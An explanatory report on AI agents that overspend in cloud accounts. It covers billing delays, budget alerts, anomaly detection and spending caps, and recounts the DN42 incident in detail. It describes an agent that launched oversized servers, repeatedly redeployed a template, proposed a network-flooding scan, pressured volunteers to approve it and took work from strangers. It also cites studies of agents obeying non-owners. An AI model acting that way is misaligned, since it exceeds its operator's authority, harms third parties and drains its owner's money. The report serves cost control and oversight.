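# Runaway AI agents in the cloud: who pays, who answers for harm, and how providers can stop them

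## Cloud accounts, AI agents and the DN42 incident

A cloud account lets a customer rent computing over the internet from a company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. The customer provides contact details and a payment card, accepts the company's terms, and can then rent servers, storage and ready-made services within minutes, usually without speaking to anyone. An AI agent is a program built around a language model. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and feeds the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it. An agent with access to a cloud account can rent servers as easily as its owner can, at any hour, and faster than anyone checks the bill. A runaway agent is one that keeps spending or acting beyond what the person who set its task intended, with nobody stopping it.

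### Paying afterwards

Most cloud services are pay-as-you-go and bill the customer after use. The provider meters what the account uses (hours of server time, gigabytes stored, gigabytes sent out, calls to a service), multiplies each quantity by its price and adds up the results. A server that rents for $2 an hour costs $1,440 if it is left running for 30 days. A program that starts twenty of them runs up the same bill in a day and a half.

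A pay-as-you-go cloud account has no prepaid balance that stops the service when it runs out. The provider in effect lends the customer the cost of what they use and collects later, usually monthly, though a card charge can come sooner. Usage appears on the customer's billing page only hours afterward. Surprise bills predate AI agents. *AWS Bill Shock Preventer* (Jamison, 2026), a page on AWS's own site for startups, ranks them among the most common pain points for young companies.

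### What a credential permits

Software that works in a cloud account needs a credential, such as a key, token or role, that lets it act there. The classic AWS credential is an access key, which consists of an identifier and a secret string. The software uses the secret to sign each request it sends. AWS checks the signature, looks up which permissions the account's owner has attached to that key, and carries out the request if the permissions cover it. No employee reviews the request. The check establishes that the sender has the key, but not who the sender is or whether the owner can afford the resulting charges, so a request signed with the key passes whether it comes from the owner's laptop, an agent or a thief. Some keys work until somebody revokes them, while other credentials expire after minutes or hours.

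To put an agent to work in the cloud, a person typically stores a credential where the agent's software can read it and describes the task in ordinary language. The model then writes a command, for example to start five servers of a given type. The software signs the command and sends it to AWS, which starts the servers and returns their identifiers for the model to use in its next command. For bigger jobs, the agent can write a template, a text file that lists every resource the job needs. An AWS service called CloudFormation creates everything in the template as one "stack". Deploying the same template again as a new stack creates a second complete set, and both sets cost money until someone deletes them.

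The company that runs the model usually bills for it separately, commonly by the amount of text processed. Logan Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, points out that spending tools for language models track only these charges. Starting a server is not a call to a model, so a limit on model spending does not limit the server bill.

### The parties and the two harms

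Up to five parties have a stake when an agent runs in the cloud. The account holder is the person or firm that signed the contract with the cloud provider and receives the bill. The operator is the person or firm that set the agent its task. The account holder and operator are often the same, and much of the difficulty in later disputes comes from cases where they differ. The cloud provider rents out the computing. The model provider runs the language model that the agent calls, and may also be the cloud provider. AWS, for example, sells access to models through its Bedrock service. An outsider is someone who is harmed by the agent's activity and has no contract about that activity with the account holder or the cloud provider.

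A runaway agent can harm the account holder by running up costs, and outsiders through abuse, such as flooding their servers with traffic until they go offline or repeatedly trying to break into them. Either harm can occur without the other. A forgotten cluster of idle servers can ruin its owner financially without affecting anyone else, while a single cheap server can attack strangers for a week and add almost nothing to the bill. A spending limit would catch the idle cluster but miss the attack. Outsiders cannot see the account holder's bill and have no authority to shut the servers down, so they have to persuade the operator or the provider to act.

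### Three situations

In the simplest case, the account holder's own agent overspends. One person owns the account, issues the credential, sets the task and gets the bill. The OECD's *AI Agent 'OpenClaw' Causes Academic Fraud and Financial Loss Amid Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, records users in China who suffered unexpected losses because an agent called OpenClaw ran continuously. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for any particular loss. The DN42 incident is a far better documented example.

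It is harder to settle who should pay when a guest's agent runs in someone else's account. Suppose a firm hires a contractor to reorganise its databases and issues a credential for the job, and the contractor's agent starts forty servers where two would do. The firm owes the provider because it holds the account, while the contractor, as the agent's operator, owes the provider nothing. The same split arises when a software company lets customers run agents inside its own cloud account and one customer's agent runs out of control. In both examples nothing was stolen, because the account holder granted the access, but the agent used it in a way the account holder never wanted.

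In the remaining situation, a criminal runs an automated workload on a stolen credential. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* retells a case that Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant, described on LinkedIn. A three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 in a single day. Attackers had extracted long-lived access keys from one of its rented servers and used them to call Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock. The agency had only been experimenting with a chatbot built for Haiku, a small model, and expected a bill under $100. But its keys gave full access to Bedrock, where AWS had enabled every model by default since 2025.

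Stolen model access is also quicker to turn into money than stolen server time. A thief who mines cryptocurrency has to start servers, avoid detection and wait days for the proceeds, whereas one who steals access to a good language model can resell calls to it immediately. The thief does not need an agent, since a simple script is enough, but the result for the account holder is much the same, because software runs up charges at machine speed under a valid key.

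### The DN42 incident

DN42, short for Decentralized Network 42, is a practice internet that volunteers run without a central authority. It has more than 1,500 separately run networks, according to dn42. Participants link their machines through encrypted tunnels and use the same routing protocol as large internet carriers, but on private addresses, where mistakes do little damage. In May 2026 an AI agent tried to join. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, a blog post by a participant, Lan Tian (2026), collected the messages and chat logs on 13 May. It is the main record of the incident, and nearly every other account derives from it.

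On 9 May an account named JertLinc3522 opened a request in the network's public registry. The poster described itself as a friendly AI agent whose user, JertLinc, wanted it to connect to DN42 and create an index of the network. It said its instructions barred it from writing code in repositories, and it asked an administrator to create the necessary entries. The deadline was the following week, when the agent's AWS key would expire.

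Newcomers create those entries themselves. According to dn42's *Getting Started*, an applicant copies the registry, adds a few text files describing themselves and the addresses they want, and submits the change as a pull request for maintainers to review. The maintainers pointed the agent to the guide, closed the request and suggested that it ask its owner for permission. In the chat channel, one participant worried about what "index" meant. Another doubted that an agent had written the message and thought the talk of deadlines suggested a scam.

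An index would require port scanning, which means sending probes to many addresses to find out which services answer. Scanning happens fairly often on DN42, and Lan Tian's post notes that many participants do not mind it. dn42's *Policies* ask people to announce scans beforehand on the mailing list and let others opt out. Lan Tian adds that the request rate should be reasonable, and the agent's planned rate was far from reasonable.

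Later the same day, with the operator's permission, the agent submitted a pull request that proposed using five m8g.12xlarge AWS servers for the scanning. InfoQ reports that each has 48 virtual processors and a network connection of 22.5 gigabits per second. The design also included load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, and Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a retelling drafted with AI help, quotes more of the request. The agent proposed what it called an "unobtrusive" hourly scan of DN42's whole block of IPv6 addresses, at a combined 100 gigabits per second.

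Many participants run DN42 on small rented servers with links of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second. The proposed traffic was a hundred times the capacity of the fastest of those links and a thousand times that of the slowest. Running the scan hourly would have made the flood more or less permanent. The scan also could not have succeeded, because the address block, fd00::/8, contains 2^120 addresses. One participant estimated that scanning a single standard subnet of 2^64 addresses at full speed would take on the order of a thousand years, and the block contains 2^56 such subnets, about 72 quadrillion. Community members thought a $5-a-month server could have handled a sensible version of the job.

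By then, according to the agent's messages, the servers were already running. The agent urged the maintainers to approve the request because the cluster was "standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour".

Some volunteers debated the plan on its merits and explained the arithmetic, and the agent revised parts of it. But Lan Tian also describes a "silent consensus" in the chat channel to waste the agent's tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) and its operator's AWS money. Participants gave the agent long calculations about address blocks. They also asked for an opt-out procedure, and that exchange ended with the agent building a website that listed participants' "DN42 Network Color and Happiness Level". One section of Lan Tian's post covers wasting AWS egress traffic, which is data leaving AWS's network that AWS charges for by volume. A maintainer also sent the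 agent to a tarpit, a site that generates endless nonsense to tie up automated readers, but this failed, and the agent replied that the page held only random words.

So people with no authority over the agent could assign it work at its operator's expense. *Agents of Chaos* reports similar failures in other agents. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents under friendly and hostile conditions, and the case studies include agents that obeyed people other than their owners and agents that consumed resources without control. Whether outsiders may lawfully run up a stranger's bill in self-defence is a separate question. In the DN42 case, the volunteers' efforts also make the final bill harder to explain, because an unknown part of it may stem from them.

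After about a day, the operator wrote on the pull request that the agent had stopped, with "the cost too high and much charges on card". The operator still asked the maintainers to merge the request, and promised to start a smaller agent with a restricted AWS key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second. None of the accounts reports that DN42 was ever scanned. The outsiders' actual loss was time, though they seem to have enjoyed some of the time they spent.

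About an hour later, on 10 May, an email to the DN42 mailing list gave the AWS bill as $6,531.30 and asked for donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum to cover it. Spread over 24 hours, that is about $272 an hour. The operator later said that the agent had repeatedly deployed the same CloudFormation template, duplicating the servers, load balancers and functions each time. One participant who refused to donate mentioned 30 AWS servers, which would be six copies of the original five, but the source of that number is unclear. The operator afterwards reported that AWS had reduced the charge to $1,894, a cut of 71 percent.

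The operator is the only source for the original bill, the card charges, the repeated deployments and the reduction. Kelly found that the registry request sits behind a sign-in and that the donation email is missing from the public mailing-list archive. Lan Tian's own post gives the bill as $6,531.30 in one place and $6,531.10 in another. The volunteers saw the plan, the messages and the website, but they could not see inside the AWS account and had only the agent's and the operator's written claims that servers were running. The blog post uses "bankrupted" as a joke, and no source mentions an insolvency.

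It is also unknown whether the operator had set up any alert or budget. The incident therefore shows only that no effective control was in place, not that AWS's warnings failed. According to Lan Tian, charges on the credit card finally got the operator's attention.

The appeal for donations failed. The operator argued that a refund was due because the agent, not a human, had made the mistake. The volunteers, who had sold the operator nothing and received none of the money, declined, and the operator left the chat room. According to InfoQ, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed".

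DN42 banned the agent and, InfoQ reports, adopted a rule that only real people can participate. The rule does not appear in the network's joining guide or in its written policies as last edited on 22 June 2026, so it may be only an understanding among the maintainers. It would also be hard to enforce. Two months before JertLinc3522 appeared, another operator's agent applied to join DN42 with a correct pull request. An agent that did the same without identifying itself as an agent would look like any other newcomer.

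## How usage becomes a bill and why alerts arrive late

The DN42 operator learned about the spending from credit card charges about a day after the servers started. Large cloud providers' billing tools are often no faster. A cost passes through several systems before the customer can see it, and each adds minutes or hours.

### From a running server to a recorded cost

Suppose an agent starts a server at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The service that runs the server measures its running time and sends usage records to the provider's central billing system, which collects records from all the services the customer uses and prices them. The first hour of usage doesn't appear in the billing console, the web page where customers see what they have spent, until the records have been priced.

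According to Microsoft's *Understand Cost Management data*, each Azure service reports usage at its own interval, so storage and server costs may show up at different times. Azure costs typically reach the console within 8 to 24 hours. Google Cloud's *Structure of Standard data export* explains that Google calculates usage and cost in hourly windows, so a server that runs all day appears as a series of one-hour entries. Those entries are usually available within a day but sometimes take longer. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* attributes the delay to the complexity of the company's billing and processing systems. AWS refreshes its cost viewer, Cost Explorer, at least once every 24 hours, but some data arrives later, according to documentation quoted in the AWS support forum thread *How long does AWS Cost Explorer take to update all data*.

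Pricing causes some of the delay. The final price of an hour of server time can depend on negotiated discounts, credits and advance commitments, so the charges shown in the console during the month are estimates. Microsoft closes a billing period up to 72 hours after it ends and may recalculate charges until then.

Providers can produce figures faster if they accept rougher ones. For some services, Google produces a usable estimate within minutes by using list prices and leaving out discounts and credits. In September 2025, Snowflake, which sells cloud data storage and analysis, began letting customers update their budgets every hour. Snowflake's *Cost management — Updating budgets more frequently* (2025) warns that the faster setting uses more computing and so costs more. Google Cloud's *Best practices for usage reporting* requires companies that sell through Google's marketplace to report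 usage within one hour, but *Understand the Cloud Billing data tables in BigQuery* offers no delivery or latency guarantee for the billing data that Google exports to customers. A day's delay is therefore at least partly the result of a choice to design billing systems for correct monthly invoices, which require little speed.

The delay can also grow without warning. In January 2026 a fault delayed Google's billing exports to BigQuery, its data analysis service. In *Google delays in Billing data export to BigQuery*, Cerrato told users of a research platform that, according to Google, costs from 10 January onward might be missing. Google fixed the fault on 18 January, according to its statement in Harness' *GCP Billing Delay* (2026). A customer whose alarms relied on those exports could have missed eight days of spending.

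### Budget alerts

A budget alert is a message that the provider sends when recorded spending passes a threshold. It does not stop the spending, and it cannot react to costs that the billing system has not yet recorded. AWS updates its budgets up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns customers that they may pass a threshold well before the alert arrives. Even if AWS metered usage instantly, a charge that just missed one update could wait 12 hours for the next. This schedule was still current on 4 December 2026, when Convective's *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit* advised clients to treat budgets as a smoke alarm.

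Azure's documented timings are slower. Microsoft evaluates budgets every 24 hours and normally sends the email within an hour of the evaluation, according to Microsoft's *Create and manage budgets*. Suppose the Monday server runs on Azure, its first charge is enough to cross the threshold, and evaluations run at 8 a.m. The charge reaches the console between 5 p.m. on Monday and 9 a.m. on Tuesday. If it arrives before Tuesday's evaluation, the email should go out by 9 a.m. that day, 24 hours after the server started. If it arrives at 9 a.m., it misses that evaluation, and the email should go out by 9 a.m. on Wednesday, 48 hours after the start. In the worst case, Microsoft's typical figures add up to 49 hours: 24 for the charge to appear, 24 until the next evaluation and one for the email.

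When actual spending reaches a threshold, AWS sends the alert only once per budget period, so a customer who overlooks the email gets no reminder for that threshold. AWS also offers alerts based on forecasts, which can warn a customer before the money is spent, but forecasts need about five weeks of usage data, which a new account opened to try out an agent doesn't have. New Azure customers may have to wait up to 48 hours before they can use all of Microsoft's cost tools.

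### Anomaly detection

With anomaly detection, the provider's software learns an account's usual spending and sends an alert when costs depart from it, rather than when they cross a fixed threshold. This can catch a sudden loss that a monthly budget alert would miss. A firm with a $20,000 budget that has spent $5,000 so far could lose another $10,000 overnight without crossing its threshold.

But the software usually works from the same late billing data. Since November 2025, AWS has compared the latest 24 hours of spending with equivalent earlier periods each time new cost data comes in (AWS, 2025). Before that, it compared unfinished calendar days with full-day totals, which slowed detection. According to the manual AWS had online in June 2026, detection could still come up to 24 hours after usage, and any service new to the customer first needed 10 days of usage history. This wait is a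 serious weakness because a thief or an overambitious agent may well use services the account holder has never touched.

Until August 2026, AWS's detector also did not monitor third-party products sold through AWS Marketplace. The June manual gave Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock as an example, and these are among the most expensive things an agent can buy. Charges for them appear on the customer's AWS bill under the name "Anthropic, PBC", so a customer who read only the bill could easily have assumed that the detector covered everything on it.

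AWS (2026) closed the gap for these models on 19 August. Its detector now monitors third-party models on Bedrock with no setup, except in AWS's regions for China and the US government. The announcement doesn't mention other Marketplace products, so the old exclusion may still apply to them. InfoQ recommended Bedrock-specific anomaly detection to catch thefts like the $14,000 one sooner, but before 19 August this would not have worked for Claude, the model the thieves used. Wider coverage also doesn't make detection faster, so a 24-hour delay would still cost $14,000 at the pace of that theft.

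Google has shortened the delay for AI services. A feature listed in Google Cloud's *Cloud Billing release notes* under 24 July 2026 uses near-real-time cost estimates to spot unusual spending on the Gemini API and Vertex AI, through which Google sells access to models. Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies* gives an expected delay of 20 to 40 minutes. The feature is still in preview, and customers cannot adjust its thresholds. It does not cover ordinary rented servers, so the owner of a cluster like DN42's would still wait for Google's standard next-day alert.

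After an alert arrives, someone has to find the cause. AWS (2026) says doing this by hand can take hours because it requires comparing cost data with records of account activity. In June, AWS added an AI tool that produces an explanation in minutes.

### Activity logs

Those records of account activity arrive much sooner than the costs. AWS keeps them in a service called CloudTrail, which logs requests made in an account, such as "start five servers of this type", and the credential used for each. CloudTrail typically delivers an entry about five minutes after the request. AWS does not guarantee that time, according to documentation quoted in *Why does CloudTrail take 10-15 minutes to log IAM user ConsoleLogin failures*, a thread whose accepted answer says CloudTrail groups events into batches. Tracebit, a security company that depends on these logs, says the usual figure was 15 minutes until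 AWS revised its documentation in March 2023.

Either figure is far shorter than the billing delay. An account holder can set an alarm for whenever anyone starts a large server, and estimate the cost by multiplying the number of servers in the log by their list price. Such an alarm could have alerted the DN42 operator when the first five servers had cost about a dollar.

CloudTrail records requests to AWS, so it can miss a running server that sends out terabytes of chargeable traffic without making a new request. Its log entries also don't include a price or show whether a request was sensible, so a company that starts hundreds of servers a day for legitimate reasons would have to work out which requests should trigger an alarm. Log alarms work best in an account where an agent has a narrow job and almost any large server would be unexpected.

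### What a delay costs

The enforcement delay is the time between a charge being incurred and a cap or a person stopping further charges. A simple formula gives the resulting overspending:

**spending beyond the threshold ≈ spending rate × enforcement delay + charges that continue after the stop**

The DN42 agent spent about $272 an hour on average. The table applies that rate, and a rate of $50,000 an hour, to the providers' documented delays. It leaves out the continuing charges and assumes that somebody acts on an alert as soon as it arrives.

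| Delay | Where it occurs | At $272 an hour | At $50,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Google's spending cap on the Gemini API | $45 | $8,300 |
| 40 minutes | Google's early anomaly alerts for AI, slow end | $180 | $33,000 |
| 8 hours | AWS budget updates, shortest usual interval | $2,180 | $400,000 |
| 24 hours | AWS anomaly detection, slow end | $6,530 | $1.2 million |
| 49 hours | Azure budget email, slow end | $13,300 | $2.45 million |

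The 10-minute figure comes from PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*, which also reports that customers pay for whatever they use in those minutes. An email takes longer to take effect because someone has to read it. If it arrived at midnight and the account holder woke at seven, the DN42 agent would spend another $1,900 in between.

Lowering the alert threshold reduces the loss only up to a point. If an agent spends $272 an hour and alerts run eight hours late, an alert set at $1 still arrives after the agent has spent about $2,180. To hold the loss to $500, the customer needs either a shorter delay or a limit on how fast the agent can spend.

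The formula also assumes a steady rate, but a runaway agent's spending may speed up. Suppose a set of servers costs $10 an hour and an agent deploys another copy every hour, much as the DN42 operator described. A single copy would cost $240 over a day. With a new copy every hour, the day's total would be $3,000, including $1,640 in the last eight hours. An account holder looking at figures eight hours old would see $1,360, less than half the true amount. When spending accelerates, the formula should use the average rate during the delay, which is higher than the average for the whole day.

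The last part of the formula covers charges that continue after somebody intervenes. When a Google spending cap takes effect, requests already under way still run to completion, and the customer pays for them as well as for storage and other persistent resources. On AWS, stopping a server may achieve nothing if it belongs to an Auto Scaling group, a set of servers that AWS keeps at a chosen size, because AWS restarts the server or launches a replacement.

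A bill can also keep rising after the spending has stopped, because records of earlier usage are still coming in. Google warns of this in documentation quoted in *How to trigger GCP budget alerts on daily basis*, a thread on its developer forum. PPC Land reports that one developer saw charges grow by $200 in 20 minutes after deleting every key. Late records or requests that were still running could explain the increase. The two look the same to an account holder during an incident, so a rising total doesn't reliably show whether the shutdown worked.

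### How much of the DN42 bill the servers explain

The five DN42 servers were m8g.12xlarge machines, which probably cost between $1.96 and $2.77 an hour each. The lower figure is the August 2026 price in AWS's main US region for the previous generation's equivalent, which has the same number of processors and the same memory and network speed, according to Holori's *AWS m7g.12xlarge Price*. The higher figure is the June price for a version of the DN42 model with built-in disks, which the DN42 servers lacked, according to Holori's *AWS m8gd.12xlarge Price*.

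At those prices, five servers cost between $235 and $332 a day, or 4 to 5 percent of the reported $6,531 bill. The 30 servers that one DN42 participant mentioned would cost between $1,410 and $1,993 if they all ran for a full day, which is less than a third of the bill. To run up the whole bill, the agent would have needed roughly 100 to 140 such servers running for a full day.

So either the agent created far more copies than anyone counted, or most of the money went on something other than server time. The design included load balancers and Lambda functions, which AWS charges for separately. Outgoing traffic could also explain the cost, since one server of this type can send about 10 terabytes an hour at full speed, but there is no evidence that the servers sent anything near that much. We would need an itemised bill to know which explanation is right.

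An agent's costs can be hard to predict from its plan. A reviewer who approved the five servers based on their hourly price would have expected a bill of about $300 a day, but the actual bill was about twenty times higher.

### Five months unnoticed at Amazon

Faster billing data would not have prevented every large overrun. Amazon, which owns AWS, spent $1.8 million on a tool that used Claude Sonnet to match author records with product listings. The project ran 860 percent over budget, and Amazon noticed only after about five months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task*, which cites a Financial Times report. The tool never shipped, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon burned $1.8M on a Claude project that ran 860% over budget* (2026). Engineers presented the case at a staff meeting on 28 July 2026, along with overruns of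 about $541,000 on a financial auditing tool and $134,000 on a logistics system. Amazon called the examples cherry-picked.

The accounts differ on whether $1.8 million was the project's total cost or its overrun, but either way the original budget was around $200,000. Spread evenly over five months, $1.8 million is about $12,000 a day, or $500 an hour, which is less than twice the DN42 agent's rate. At that pace the project would have used up its budget in under three weeks, and even a two-day billing delay would have left Amazon more than four months to react. The cost data must have been available for most of that time, but Amazon failed to get it to someone with a reason to look at it and the authority to stop the project.

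Anomaly detection is also poorly suited to this sort of overspending. A detector that compares today's costs with those of recent days will flag a jump, but after a few weeks at $12,000 a day, it will treat that amount as normal.

Amazon is probably not alone. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, told Axios in *Databricks rolls out AI spend controls* that he had seen companies go from almost no AI costs to accidental monthly bills in the tens of millions of dollars. Wendell named no customers, and Databricks had an interest in making the problem sound large because it was launching a product to control such spending. According to The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*, Amazon's engineers are building automated controls that cap a project's spending before the invoice arrives, so that the company doesn't have to rely on people to notice.

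## Spending caps that cut off usage

With a spending cap, the provider blocks or pauses further usage once spending reaches a set amount, so the cap can work when nobody is monitoring the account. Most of the caps that cloud and AI companies now offer date from 2026. Baker (2026), in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, counted five introduced between 18 June and 26 August, though at least two replaced or restored older limits.

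### Two ways to enforce a limit

Providers usually enforce a cap by keeping a running total of the month's recorded costs and blocking further usage once the total reaches the limit. This works for anything the provider can bill, even if the cost can't be known beforehand. But the total lags as much as the billing data does, so the customer exceeds the limit by roughly the spending rate times the enforcement delay.

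The alternative is to set money aside before each request runs. The software that enforces the limit takes five steps:

1. Estimate the most that the request could cost.
2. Reserve that amount if enough money is left, and otherwise refuse the request.
3. Run the request.
4. Settle the reservation by recording what the request actually cost.
5. Release the unused part so that other requests can use it.

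Let L be the limit, S the money already spent and R the money reserved for requests still running. A new request that could cost at most m may start only if

**S + R + m ≤ L**

When it starts, R rises by m. When it finishes at an actual cost of c, R falls by m and S rises by c. If c never exceeds m, S + R cannot exceed L, so the bill can't either.

For a language model, m is easy to calculate because the caller already has the input and can cap the answer's length. Suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. A request with 20,000 tokens of input and an answer of up to 12,000 tokens costs at most $0.10 + $0.30 = $0.40.

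Agents often send many requests at once, and they can exceed the cap if the software reads the balance and subtracts each reservation in separate steps. Suppose $10 is left and an agent sends 50 requests at the same moment, each with a $0.40 reservation. The software can check all 50 against the $10 balance before subtracting any reservation. All 50 then start, and the agent can spend $20.

The reservation therefore has to be atomic, meaning the check and the subtraction happen as one operation that no other request can interrupt. A database can do this with a single instruction to subtract $0.40 if at least $0.40 remains. Then 25 requests start and 25 fail. If the first 25 cost only $0.10 each, the software records $2.50 as spent and releases the other $7.50, and the agent can retry the requests that failed.

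The agent in this example could have afforded all 50 requests at their real cost, but half of them had to wait because the software reserved the worst-case cost for each one. If a program crashes after reserving money, the money stays locked up unless the reservation expires. But if the reservation expires while the request is still running, the agent can go over the limit.

Amazon Braket, through which AWS rents out quantum computers, lets customers set a spending limit for each quantum device. Before creating a task, Braket checks whether its cost would exceed the remaining budget and rejects it if so, according to AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025). Braket can work out the price in advance because the customer states at submission how many times the device should run the circuit. The limits don't cover simulators, notebook servers,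 hybrid jobs (which combine quantum and ordinary computing) or tasks run in reserved time slots. The announcement doesn't explain how Braket handles two tasks that arrive at the same time.

Reserving money in advance works badly for ordinary servers, which have no final price because they run until somebody stops them. The provider would have to reserve money for an hour or a day at a time and stop the server when the money ran out. Data traffic is even harder to handle, because a provider that reserved enough for a server sending data at full speed would turn away most customers with small budgets, although hardly any server sends that much. These problems may be partly why caps on general cloud services add up the cost afterwards.

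### Google Cloud

Google Cloud launched Spend Caps as a public preview on 28 July 2026. Each cap covers one service in one project and runs for a month (Nambi, 2026, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*). A customer who wants to cap three services in two projects therefore needs six caps. At launch, customers could cap four services: the Gemini API, Agent Platform, Cloud Run and Cloud Run Functions. The last two run customers' programs on demand. Customers could not cap ordinary rented servers.

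Google emails the billing administrators and project owners when spending reaches 50, 80 and 100 percent of the cap, and then blocks further chargeable use of the capped service in that project. It deletes nothing, and the project's other services keep running. For AI services, the cap takes effect within minutes of spending reaching the limit. Nambi promises this only for AI, so a cap on Cloud Run may react more slowly.

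After a cap cuts off usage, the customer still pays for storage, requests already under way, and fixed commitments, such as model capacity reserved in advance or a promise to buy a certain amount of computing in return for a discount. The cap also covers only some services and projects, so an agent with a capped Gemini API and broad permissions could still start ordinary servers or open a new project that has no cap.

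The block stays in place until someone with the right permissions lifts it in the billing console. That takes one click, but nobody may be available to do it. If a company's chatbot reaches its cap at 3 a.m. on a Saturday, it may stay down until Monday. A shop's most expensive day for computing is probably also its best day for sales, so a cap based on an average month would take the shop offline that day. Nambi suggests applying caps to test and development environments, where an outage does little harm.

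An attacker can also cause the outage deliberately. Suppose a company runs a public chatbot with a monthly cap of $1,000. A stranger writes a script that sends it long, expensive questions until it reaches the cap and goes offline for every customer. If the company raises the cap, the stranger can run the script again. Without a cap, the chatbot would stay online, but the company's bill would keep growing. The company is vulnerable and pays for the attacker's questions either way, but a cap also lets the attacker choose when the service goes down.

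The usual defence is to limit how much each visitor can use, so that one visitor cannot exhaust the budget, and to keep the cap on the service as a last resort. Putting internal tools in a separate project with their own cap also helps, because otherwise an attack on the public chatbot cuts off the staff's tools too.

### AWS

AWS has for some time let customers attach actions to a budget. According to AWS's *Configuring budget actions*, an action can apply a policy that restricts what the account may do, or it can target specific servers and databases. It runs either automatically or after a person approves it. AWS also publishes instructions for customers to build a "circuit breaker" that revokes developers' access when a budget passes its threshold.

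Both depend on AWS's slow budget updates, and both need careful setup to stop an agent. An action that targets specific servers doesn't affect servers the agent starts later, and a policy that forbids new servers leaves existing ones running.

AWS is introducing a proper spending cap. By late August 2026, it had published a guide to "spend limits", which set the most a customer will pay for a project in a month, before tax. According to the guide, AWS was releasing the feature to a limited number of customers. AWS did not say how many, but the feature was probably not widely available by December, since Convective still told clients in its guide of 4 December that AWS had no hard limit.

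A customer on a paid plan can set spend limits on up to ten projects. The lowest limit allowed is $20 or AWS's conservative estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is higher. AWS bases that estimate on the month so far, the resources now running and the previous month. The floor is meant to keep normal variation from shutting a project down, but according to the guide, a high figure for the previous month becomes the minimum. After an accident like the DN42 operator's, a customer who wanted a $50 limit in June might have been unable to set one below the thousands because of the previous month's overspending.

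AWS sends notices at 50, 75 and 90 percent of the limit, and when the project is on course to reach it within ten days. Customers can also switch on three controls that take effect before the project is expected to reach its limit. About seven days before, AWS stops the project from creating new resources. About five days before, it pauses idle resources, and about four days before, it pauses the most expensive active ones.

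"Pausing" can be far more drastic than the word suggests. For the most expensive active resources, it means the following:

| Resource | What AWS does | What the customer has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Rented server | Copies its attached disks, then terminates it and releases its fixed internet addresses | Start a new server from the copies and arrange new addresses |
| Database | Stops it, while storage charges continue | Start it again |
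| Lambda function | Disconnects whatever triggers it | Reconnect the triggers |
| Reserved capacity for a Bedrock model | Deletes the capacity, along with the weights of any custom model | Train the custom model again |

The copies cover only the disks attached over the network (EBS volumes), so anything held only in the server's memory or on a built-in disk is lost. Losing a fixed internet address can also break connections with partners who admit traffic only from that address. A custom model may have taken days and a good deal of money to train, and AWS keeps only the training data, so a customer who switches on this control to save money could pay for the training twice. The guide states that deleting the capacity is the only way to stop the charges for it.

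If the project reaches the limit, AWS stops all of the project's resources and keeps the data. The customer can reactivate the project by raising the limit, though some resources may need a manual restart. After 90 days without action, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. That is plenty of time for a company with staff watching the account, but a student or a volunteer group could easily miss the emails for that long.

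The early controls suit a project that drifts over its budget during a month, but a runaway agent spends too fast for them to take effect in time. At the DN42 agent's average of $272 an hour, spending would reach a $500 limit in less than two hours, so the seven-day, five-day and four-day marks would all pass before AWS's billing data showed any of it. The control on idle servers wouldn't apply, because AWS counts a server as idle only after 14 days of almost no activity. Stopping new resources would be the most useful of the three, since the DN42 agent reportedly kept deploying the same template.

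The guide doesn't say how soon the project is paused after it reaches the limit. It describes spend limits as a type of AWS budget, which suggests a delay of several hours. But it also promises that the limit keeps the bill from exceeding the chosen amount, and its rules for reactivating a project mention "usage that was not charged". AWS may therefore stop billing at the limit even if the servers keep running for a while. To reactivate the project, the customer would then have to set a new limit high enough to include the uncharged usage. If that reading is right, a slow cap could still protect the customer, and AWS would bear the cost of the delay.

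AWS checks one kind of purchase, domain registration, in advance. The purchase fails if it would cost more than the limit allows, and a customer can buy only one domain every 24 hours. Checking first is easy because a domain is a single purchase with a known price.

Azure has a spending limit only for subscriptions that run on credit, such as free trials and subscriptions that give some developers a monthly credit. Microsoft turns the limit on by default. As of 2025, the limit equalled the credit, and Azure disabled the customer's services when the credit ran out. Customers could remove the limit but could not choose another amount, and ordinary pay-as-you-go subscriptions did not have one.

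### Limits on calls to models

Other caps cover only what an agent spends on the language model. Cloudflare, which carries and filters web traffic for other companies, runs a service called AI Gateway that passes requests from a customer's software to model providers. In June, the company added spending limits to the service in an open beta (Cloudflare, 2026). The gateway calculates the price of each request from the model's price list and keeps a running total in dollars. A limit can apply to one model, provider, team or user for a day, a week or a month.

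When spending reaches the limit, the gateway blocks further requests by default, but a customer can have it send them to a fallback model instead. This partly answers the objection that caps cause outages, because a chatbot that switches to a cheaper model gives worse answers but stays online. Every request passes through the gateway, so it doesn't have to wait for a provider's billing data. Parallel requests could still overshoot the limit unless Cloudflare reserves money for them first, which it doesn't mention in its announcement.

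The gateway also relies on labels from the customer's software to identify which user or team sent a request, and it doesn't verify them. An agent that can edit those labels could charge its usage to another team. A feature in closed beta fixes this by tying each request to a verified identity. Each agent can have its own identity, so a company can cut off one without stopping the rest. An agent that also holds a key from the model provider can still bypass the gateway and all of these controls.

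AWS announced a similar product, Amazon Bedrock Gateway, at its annual conference. *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (Ross Kelly, 1 December 2026) reports that administrators can choose which models each user or group may use, set a dollar limit for each, and block spending once someone reaches the limit. The article does not make clear whether the block is automatic. If an administrator has to impose it, the feature is closer to an alert with a manual shutoff than to a spending cap.

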